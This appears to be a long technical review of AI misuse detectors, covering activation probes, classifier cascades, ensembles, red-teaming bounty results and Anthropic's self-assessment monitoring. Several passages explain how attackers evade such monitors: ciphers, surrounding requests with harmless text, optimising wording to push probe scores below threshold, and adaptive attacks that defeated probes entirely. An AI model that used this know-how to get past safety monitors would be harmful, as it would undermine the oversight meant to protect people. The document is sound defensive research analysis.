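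The probe's AUROC on encoded requests was about 60%, close to chance, before the model learned the ciphers, and about 98.85% afterwards, compared with 99.90% on plain text. The weights that detected harmful requests in English therefore also worked on encoded ones once the model could decode them. This is unusually direct evidence that a decoded request produces much the same activations as a plain one.

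The cipher still weakened detection. The probe's AUROC was 98.85%, which means it ranked a random harmless input above a random harmful one about eleven times as often as on plain text. The ordinary AUROC also doesn't show how many attacks the probe would catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. He and colleagues used fixed ciphers and didn't optimise any attack against the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe could surround the request with harmless text, or search for wording that keeps the activations below the threshold while the model still answers.

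## Cascades, ensembles and whether detectors make different errors

An operator can use a probe and a text classifier together. A cascade saves compute by running the more compute-intensive detector on only part of the traffic. An ensemble combines their scores to try to catch more attacks. The saving from a cascade is easy to calculate, but the gain from an ensemble depends on whether the two detectors miss different attacks, which few researchers have measured.

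### Two thresholds and an average

Kramár and colleagues define a cascade by two thresholds on the probe's logit, $t_0$ and $t_1$. The system passes an input as harmless if the logit is below $t_0$, flags it if the logit is above $t_1$, and sends everything in between to a second detector that uses more compute. With thresholds of −2 and 5, a prompt with a logit of 1 goes to the second detector, while one with a logit of 6 is blocked immediately. An operator who doesn't want the probe to block inputs on its own can drop the upper threshold, as Anthropic's cascades do, so that the probe either passes an input or sends it to the second detector.

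When Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, escalating more inputs to the language model reduced errors only up to a point. Beyond that point errors rose, presumably because the language model replaced some of the probe's correct answers with wrong ones.

For an escalated input, the system has two scores and can average them. In Anthropic's production system, Cunningham and colleagues use

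$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a logit of 1 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.8, so the classifier clears a mildly suspicious exchange. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −1, the result is 1.2, and the exchange remains suspicious.

By the cost formula given earlier, $C = C_1 + f\,C_2$, the saving depends mainly on the escalated share $f$. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% of the protected model's compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that costs 25%. The total is

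$$0.1\% + 0.055 \times 25\% \approx 1.5\%$$

which is about 17 times cheaper than running the classifier on everything. The escalated traffic accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, so halving the escalated share would make the cascade about 32 times cheaper.

A first stage that is a language model saves much less compute. In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second on the same input and escalated about 10% of traffic. Together they used about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute the second would use alone on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's total.

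The saving has a price, because the second stage never receives what the first stage passes. For a cascade in which the probe only clears or escalates,

$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{escalated} \mid \text{harmful}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmful, escalated})$$

If the probe misses 3 of every 100 attacks, the cascade misses at least 3%, even with a perfect second stage. If the second stage catches 95% of the other 97, the cascade catches about 92. The operator therefore needs to set the probe's threshold low, which is practical because escalating a harmless request uses extra compute but doesn't bother the user. A probe that escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic flags 55 times as many harmless inputs as one that blocks requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

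### Why the errors have to differ

Averaging two scores helps when their errors partly cancel. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, harmful and harmless, and harmful inputs score 4 points higher on average. If the two detectors' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ within each class, their average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, while the gap stays at 4 points.

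| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard deviation of the average | Attacks caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as one detector) | 1.00 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 99.5% |

Combining two detectors that rank every input the same way brings no gain, however accurate they are. Much of the possible gain remains when their correlation is 0.5.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the relevant quantity is how often both detectors miss the same attack. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, then

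$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the correlation between their misses. Two detectors that each miss 10% jointly miss 1% if $\varphi$ is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1.

A positive correlation between two detectors' misses doesn't prove that they share a flaw. Suppose both detectors always catch the easiest 80% of attacks, and each independently misses half of the remaining 20%. Each then misses 10% of all attacks, and they jointly miss 5%. The correlation across all attacks is 0.44, only because the same attacks are harder for both detectors to catch.

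Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations among detectors of dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a production database. Yang tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and several prompted language models on 560 actions that should be blocked. The rules missed 13.4% and one of the language models missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, nearly five times the 1.1% expected from independent errors. Between 32% and 62% of the correlation between language models came from some actions being harder for all of them, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

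These detectors read only text, so the study doesn't measure what a probe would add. It does show that adding a different kind of detector can catch more of what the others miss than adding another good detector of the same kind. Yang took each possible set of three language models and added either the fourth model or the rules. Summed over the four sets, the fourth model caught 22 dangerous actions that the three had missed, and the rules caught 86. If an answer asking for human review counts as a catch, the totals are 21 and 31. Nobody was adapting attacks to these detectors, and the rules missed 53% on a set of actions they weren't written for.

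Activation-based and text-based scores may differ in the same way, as Anthropic's rank correlations suggested. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an unrelated task. Scores that used model internals mostly correlated with one another, as did scores that didn't use them, but there was little correlation between the two groups. However, most of the internal scores also correlated strongly with a token's position in the text. Scores can agree with each other and differ from another group because they all track something irrelevant, so low correlation between two detectors is useful only if both are also accurate.

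Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations more directly, with 15 defences and 19 attacks. They found no single best defence, but some combinations greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The study covered only input guards, output guards and changes to the prompt, not defences that work inside the model.

### Probes and language models on high-stakes conversations

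McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, ran a fuller test of a probe combined with a language model. They aimed to detect high-stakes conversations rather than jailbreaks. A conversation is high-stakes if the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, so a patient's legitimate question about a dangerous drug interaction would count. The study is therefore good evidence about how to combine detectors but only indirect evidence about detecting jailbreaks.

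They trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples from GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and red-teaming prompts. All the probes compute a logit $z_t$ for each token or for an average of tokens, but they combine the tokens differently. They take the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over 40 neighbouring tokens, or a weighted average:

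$$z = \sum_t w_t z_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q_t}}{\sum_s e^{q_s}}$$

In the softmax probe, $q_t = z_t/5$, so high-scoring tokens get more weight. In the attention probe, $q_t$ comes from a second set of trained weights, so the probe can learn separately which tokens matter and what they imply. But the attention probe can also put its weight on the wrong tokens. In one example, "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes.

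The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. This ranking of probes may not hold for jailbreaks hidden in long prompts. In the earlier example of a 5,000-token prompt with 50 suspicious tokens, the softmax probe's score is −1.62, so it would let the prompt through, as the mean probe does.

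The study compared its probes with six prompted Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and four models of 1 to 12 billion fine-tuned on the same synthetic examples as the probes. Each prompted model was scored by the relative probability it gave to two possible verdicts. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as the models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

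The paper's estimate is 16,384 operations per token for the attention probe and 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model, a ratio of about a million. The probe's figure should probably be doubled because it applies two sets of weights, which would still leave a ratio of about half a million. The comparison assumes that Llama 3.3 70B is already answering the user.

The probe also adapted to new data with few labelled examples. In a shorter account of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the test domains raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models scored. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same examples, so the extra data may explain the probe's advantage.

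The combined detector ranks all conversations by probe score and sends the $k$% closest to the median to a language model. With $k = 40$, these are the conversations between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Their final score is the average of the probe's and the language model's scores, and the rest keep the probe's score.

Combining the probe with a language model gave a higher AUROC than either detector alone for every language model except the strongest, the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Even a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, which alone did worse than the probe, improved the result, so the two must have made partly different errors. No combination paired two text classifiers, which might also have improved on each other, so the gain doesn't show that activations were the reason.

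A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did as well when it judged only the 40% of conversations nearest the median as when it judged all of them. This cut its compute by a factor of 2.5, a modest saving. Escalating only 5.5% would have saved far more, but here it would have lost part of the gain in accuracy.

The routing rule also depends on the test data. Half the conversations were high-stakes, so the median score lies near the boundary between the classes, where the probe is least certain. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the median request is harmless and nearly all the suspicious ones are at the top of the ranking. The same rule would then send harmless requests to the language model and leave the suspicious ones to the probe. An operator looking for jailbreaks needs to escalate the highest scores, as Anthropic does.

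Neither rule fixes the probe's confident mistakes. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult prompts by hand, the probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". A language model could correct that error if the system escalated the prompt. But they also lowered the probe's score for a harmful request by placing it after a harmless one about a holiday itinerary, and a cascade that escalates only high scores could let such a request through.

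### Seven safeguards under an attacker who adapts

Most studies of combined detectors, including that of McKenzie and colleagues, used fixed test sets. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) instead tested each safeguard, and all of them together, against automated attacks that took the safeguards into account. They ran the study on Vicuna 7B, which has weak safety training, and repeated it on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

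Two safeguards check the text for unusual tokens: a likelihood filter, similar to a perplexity filter, and a simple statistic that uses no model. Two more are linear probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early one. The rest are an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and an aggregator that takes a vote over the model's answers to randomly altered copies of the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. The table gives the results on Vicuna.

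| Safeguard | Attack success, first attack | Attack success, second attack | Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

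Only the guard model gave much protection against the first attack. The second attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget but got past the guard model six times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of attempts against the guard model still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so there is little sign that the guard helped. Their refusal prompt was useless against the first attack but worked best against the second. An operator who tested with only one attack would have kept the wrong safeguard for the other.

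#### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse. Attacking each safeguard separately shows whether the same harmful requests can get past both, though possibly with different prompts. Giving both safeguards the same prompts shows whether they fail on the same input, the information needed for the joint-miss formula. Only an attack on the assembled system shows how vulnerable it will be in deployment.

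They first used separate attacks, and the correlation $\varphi$ between successful attacks ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model. This is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it appears, because two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind it ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

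Most of the correlation came from the requests. To separate the difficulty of request $i$ from the strength of safeguard $d$, they fitted the model

$$\log\frac{p_{d,i}}{1-p_{d,i}} = \alpha_d + u_i$$

where $p_{d,i}$ is the probability that the attack succeeds, $\alpha_d$ depends only on the safeguard and $u_i$ only on the request. If difficulty were all that the safeguards shared, the model predicts an average correlation of 0.487, compared with the 0.585 they observed. A second method, which controls for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard, removed 71% of the correlation. On Llama 2 it removed only 34%, so the share depends on the protected model.

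The result doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently or that no two share a flaw. The typical 95% interval for one pair was 0.343 wide, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between pairs.

On shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both returned Vicuna's answers. A high correlation can therefore mean that neither detector is blocking anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts to reveal such cases.

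The combined system did worse than the separate tests suggested. When the six safeguards other than the guard model were attacked separately, 47% of requests got past all of them. When the six were attacked together, 57% of requests succeeded, compared with 65% against the best safeguard alone. On Llama 2, the rates were 1% in the separate tests, 6% against the six together and 5% against the best one alone, so the other five added no visible protection.

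Multiplying the six success rates in the table would have predicted a combined success rate of 14% on Vicuna. That calculation is wrong because about a quarter of the attacks fail even with no safeguard, and multiplying counts those failures again for each safeguard added. With the guard model included, the full set let through 2% of attacks and the guard model alone let through 3%, a difference too small to interpret.

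#### What the two probes detected

In an ordinary test, the middle-layer probe separated JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89% of plain harmful requests. It blocked none of the 300 prompts from the first adaptive attack. The attack had lowered their scores to −10.5 or less, below the threshold of −5.2.

On Llama 2, the same type of probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests when the model was unprotected. A detector's block rate is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it adds to a model that already refuses harmful requests.

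The early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643 but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it had largely learned to tell prompt sources apart rather than to detect harm. This matches Fomin's finding that activations identify the dataset a prompt came from. The two probes, which were the pair with the highest correlation, may therefore be correlated more because both respond to the source of the prompts than because both detect harm.

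Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes failed so completely under attack that it is risky to infer an ensemble's robustness from errors on a fixed test set. Anthropic's probe and classifier may well make different errors on attacks collected earlier, but if an attacker can push the probe's score this low, averaging the two scores would hide attacks that the classifier would have caught alone. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes are much simpler than Anthropic's. They read one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and judge only the prompt, while Anthropic's probe reads every layer and keeps scoring as the model generates its answer.

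#### False refusals add up

Alotaibi and Ahmed's system has seven safeguards, any of which can block a request. If their errors had been independent, together they would have refused 81% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. When tested separately, they often refused the same ones, so their combined refusals covered only 60%. This overlap is useful because each additional safeguard then blocks fewer harmless prompts that the others would have allowed.

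The assembled system refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. The refusal prompt and the aggregator change what the model generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The system also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts sampled from OR-Bench.

Setting each threshold separately doesn't control this total. The middle-layer probe's threshold, chosen to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. Anthropic's ensembles avoid the problem by using one threshold for the combined score. If an ensemble catches more attacks at the same refusal rate, the second detector has improved detection. When each detector can block on its own, the system may catch more attacks only because it refuses more prompts.

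## Human red-teaming and live traffic

People write the attacks in a fixed test set before they see the detector, so the test measures how well the detector handles existing attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attacks took each safeguard into account, but they followed a predetermined search procedure and targeted small open models. A paid red-teamer can spend a hundred hours on one system, learn from its refusals and drop an approach that stops working. Red-teamers also attack the whole product, including parts that no test set covers. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier can act as jailbreaks even when the classifier works.

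Live traffic includes the ordinary users that a red-teaming campaign lacks. It shows how many requests a detector refuses and how many it sends to a second stage, and the second number largely determines how much compute a cascade uses. But nobody labels the traffic, so missed attacks don't appear in the figures, and refusal rates alone can make a weak detector look good. In November 2026, Anthropic made a similar point about testing models. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, and asked for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

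### Four systems for the same threat

Cunningham and colleagues report red-teaming and traffic results for four successive systems. All four are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their classifiers were trained on synthetic data written according to a constitution.

The oldest system follows the 2025 design, with an input classifier fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller output classifier that reads only the response. The second system replaces both with a single exchange classifier. Anthropic reused the existing input classifier for this role, with no extra training on responses. To save compute, the classifier stores its computation for the earlier text and processes only each new batch of tokens.

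In the third system, a small exchange classifier screens all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times its size, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The production system first uses a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The system then averages the two scores as described earlier.

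| System | Protected model | Relative compute | Requests refused on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe-first production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute column covers only the safeguards and sets the oldest system at 100.

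### How much of the saving comes from the probe

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from using two stages. Anthropic had also moved to a newer classifier model and made its software more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a factor of 3, though their other figures suggest about 2.3. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's 27.8 units, or 21.4 units, which leaves 6.4 for the second stage. Because the second stage runs on about a tenth of the traffic, running it on everything would take about 64 units, compared with 150 for the older classifier.

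Replacing the first text classifier with a probe saves the 21.4 units of compute that the classifier used. The probe also sends fewer exchanges to the second stage, only 5.5%, and 5.5% of 64 units is 3.5, the total that the paper reports for the production system. The probe's own compute is too small to affect that total. Of the 24.3 units saved in this last step, 88% therefore come from replacing the classifier with a probe that reuses the protected model's activations, and the rest from sending fewer exchanges to the second stage.

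This saving is well supported because it is based on a month of real traffic and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which requests were harmful. Its size would vary with the users, though. If the probe escalated 20% of exchanges on a service for biologists, the system would need about 13 units instead of 3.5.

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the production system with the exchange classifier, so it includes gains from the newer classifier model and better software. The eightfold reduction from the cascade is the fairer measure of the probe's contribution. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead of the original Constitutional Classifiers at 23.7%. If the oldest of the four systems had a similar overhead, the production system would add about 0.8%.

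### Refusals on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than either. The cascade refused about 360 requests per million, while the production system refused about 500, almost 40% more.

That difference may come from the traffic. For the earlier systems, the team counted refusals in the first week after deployment. For the production system, it ran a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the probe and the classifier scored real requests to Sonnet 4.5 but blocked nothing. The users, the protected model and the season all differed. Users in a shadow deployment also see no refusals, so they have no reason to rephrase and try again. A live system might therefore record more refusals.

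All these rates count correct refusals along with mistaken ones, so the production system would have wrongly blocked at most about one request in 2,000. The false-alarm rate could still be much higher among chemists and biologists, whose questions the probe flagged more often in Anthropic's static tests.

### Vulnerabilities per million queries

In each campaign, red-teamers received eight questions about weapons and access to the protected model. Anthropic offered a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a single strategy that obtained detailed answers to as many of the questions as possible. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

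Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on at least six of the eight questions. Because the campaigns differed in size, they divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They count only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to leave out people who used the access for other work.

With so few vulnerabilities, chance matters a great deal. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution:

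$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{n}}{n!}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the expected number of vulnerabilities found in a campaign of that size. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of $\lambda$ at which a campaign would find $n$ or more vulnerabilities only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which it would find $n$ or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For one vulnerability found, the interval is 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries.

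| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals include every rate between 10 and 20 per million. The overall rate across the campaigns is 12.4 per million. If the systems had all been equally hard to break, the campaigns would have found 8.6, 2.8, 7.1 and 2.5 vulnerabilities on average, which is not far from the actual counts of 13, 2, 5 and 1.

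Two systems can differ in strength even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison helps. If the oldest system and the production system had the same true rate, a split of their 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the production system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result at least that good would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, but grouping the systems after seeing the results makes this evidence look stronger than it is.

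The comparison between the cascade and the production system is the most relevant to activations, because the main change was from a text classifier to a probe. The campaigns give no real evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break. The vulnerability counts were five against one, but the cascade received almost three times as many queries, and two equally strong systems would produce a split at least this favourable to the probe about half the time. The campaigns also don't show any loss of robustness in exchange for the saving, although a vulnerability rate three times the cascade's would still fit inside the production system's interval.

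Even these intervals are probably too narrow. A red-teamer who finds one weakness can turn it into several successful submissions, and one especially skilled participant can account for much of a campaign's total. The total therefore varies more than it would if successes were independent.

Query counts are also an imperfect measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system, which works out to about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, many queries probably came from scripts or repeated small changes to the same prompt. Participants who automate more can lower the measured vulnerability rate even if the system is no stronger. The paper doesn't give total hours for the other three campaigns, so readers can't compare vulnerabilities per hour across campaigns.

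It does report how long participants said they needed for a successful attack. The production system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and the fastest discovery on each of the other systems took less. This is weaker evidence of the production system's robustness than it seems, because the fastest of 13 discoveries would tend to be quicker than a single one even if the systems were equally hard to break. One attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

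### What changed between campaigns

The exchange classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the older system, but it also used a larger model to judge the output, so the campaigns don't show how much of the improvement came from reading the prompt and how much from the larger model. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic changed the rules before testing the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading lists, to practise on. It stopped charging queries against a limited credit. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and paid more for strategies that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only some. Practice material and a larger prize should help attackers, which would make the later systems look weaker than they are. Lower rewards for partial success could make them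 look stronger, because an attack that answers six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability but earned less than before. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

The protected model also changed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because Sharma and colleagues found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. But that finding came from classifiers that run separately from the protected model. It is less reassuring for the production system, where the probe reads the protected model's own activations, so a different model needs a different probe.

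The paper also emphasises that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system, meaning one that works on all eight questions. Elsewhere it defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it was universal by that definition.

Participants in the bounty programme also found no attack on the cascade that passed on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report whether expert red-teamers found any for the production system. It thanks AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but doesn't give their results. The evidence for improved robustness is therefore suggestive at best, and the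 bounty results alone are little guide to how the production system would fare against a well-equipped team.

### Self-assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed self-assessment, another way to reuse the protected model's computation. Claude reviews each conversation right after answering. According to Business Today, the output is a short internal verdict that can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused. The user never sees it. Anthropic has run the system on a large part of its traffic since June 2026, and it works on every model released since Claude Fable 5.

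A hidden instruction at the end of the conversation triggers the review, so the system can reuse what the model has already computed and process only the new text. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bangladeshi newspaper article that credits India Today, reports that the review adds about 10 tokens per check and takes less than 2% of total compute. The two figures are consistent, since the average response in Anthropic's 2025 sample of real conversations had 607 tokens, and 10 more would add 1.6%. The percentage would be higher for a service that gives very short answers.

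Self-assessment starts from activations that the protected model has already computed, like a probe, but gives its verdict as text, as a prompted monitor does. An operator can change what it detects by changing the instruction. The most similar method is the baseline in Anthropic's 2025 study in which the protected model answered a question about its own prompt, although Anthropic has also trained Claude for self-assessment.

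Prothom Alo compares self-assessment's overhead of less than 2% with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16% for OpenAI's. The 24% evidently refers to the January 2025 classifiers. By the estimate above, Anthropic's probe-first system already adds less than 1%, so self-assessment doesn't have the lowest overhead of Anthropic's options. Its main advantage is that it covers fraud, cyberattacks and child abuse as well as weapons.

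#### Agreement with a stronger classifier

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Prothom Alo presents these as shares of all harmful conversations, but Business Today more precisely reports that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged the conversations first. The figures therefore measure agreement between two detectors, and a harmful conversation that both missed would not lower the detection rates.

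Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of all harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches none of the ones the classifier misses. Self-assessment would then catch 62% of all harmful conversations, not 78%. The measured false-positive rate, however, could make self-assessment look worse than it is, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false alarm.

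A rate of 1% is also high for live traffic. It means 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, twenty times the 500 requests per million that the production system refused. The same threshold would be unusable for blocking, but Anthropic can accept it here because self-assessment only marks conversations for later investigation, and investigators can start with the high-priority ones.

To test unfamiliar threats, researchers removed some kinds of fraud and cyberattack from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of them. Probes often lost much of their accuracy in similar held-out tests. But the 90% figure was published without a false-positive rate, and a model as capable as Fable 5 had presumably learned about fraud before this training began. Self-assessment has also found more misuse than any test set contains. According to Prothom Alo, in August 2026 it detected more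 than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse connected to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities.

#### Results against deliberate attackers

Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests were much less favourable. Attackers succeeded in 79% of cases with no safeguards, 54% with self-assessment alone and 25% with a separate safeguard that blocks harmful activity in real time. Self-assessment can't block anything, so Anthropic presumably counted an attack as a failure once the system had flagged it.

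On that reading, self-assessment stopped about 32% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (25 of every 79), and the real-time safeguard stopped about 68% (54 of every 79). In the other test, self-assessment had flagged 94% of high-priority conversations. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap, including the types of harm and how each test counted success. One obvious possibility is that most people who misuse a chatbot make little effort to hide it, while the attackers in the cyber tests were trying to avoid detection. Anthropic warns that self-assessment may miss activity when users deliberately try to evade it.

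The reports don't specify whether the real-time safeguard reads text, activations or both, or how much compute it uses, so the test can't be used to compare those designs. The test does show that a detector can agree with a stronger one on most ordinary traffic and still miss more than half of determined attacks.

### What other deployments disclose

OpenAI also uses two stages, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns biology, followed by a classifier that uses more compute. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting a jailbreak, because it doesn't require telling a student from an attacker. But every biology student's question then goes to the second stage. This should matter little for a general chatbot but a good deal for a service used mainly by biologists.

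Anthropic says less about how it protects its newest models than it did about the 2025 and 2026 research systems. In its launch text for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic calls the classifiers "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. They cover cybersecurity, research biology and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The wording suggests that the classifiers are models that read text, but it doesn't rule out a probe as the first stage.

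#### Visible and invisible detectors

When one of Fable 5's safeguards detected a request for help with developing frontier language models, the product at first gave worse answers without notifying the user. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic dropped this practice within days, after heavy criticism. Flagged requests now go visibly to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, according to a statement that Simon Willison reproduces on his blog.

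In the same statement, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained why it had chosen secrecy: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." It said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target and cause very few false positives. More generally, attackers learn from each visible refusal that their last attempt failed, and red-teamers use that information to improve the next one. Self-assessment gives no such signal, so it is harder to probe, but it lets the harmful answer through and relies on someone acting afterwards.

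#### Test results before deployment

The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year red-teaming Claude and drew up a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *nuclear safeguards for ai* reports that the classifier caught almost 95% of harmful synthetic conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. But the test was small, and showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, all of which must resemble real ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic had begun running the classifier on a limited amount of live traffic, which is the natural way to find out how often it flags legitimate researchers.

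Anthropic disclosed that, in live use, its safeguards against distillation cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that other companies extracted by 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Anthropic calls these safeguards "roughly as robust" as its protection against biological weapons. The comparison is loose, because distillation takes huge numbers of queries and leaves a pattern across many accounts, while a single detailed answer about a weapon can do harm. An operator also has no count of the weapons questions its detector missed that would be comparable to counting extracted tokens before and after a change.

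#### Traffic outside the detector

A detector protects only the traffic that passes through it, however accurate it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing Anthropic's own risk report, describes a gap in coverage from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, and many of the outside vendors who vetted these people lacked adequate screening. The gap overlapped with the month in which Anthropic measured the production system's refusal rate.

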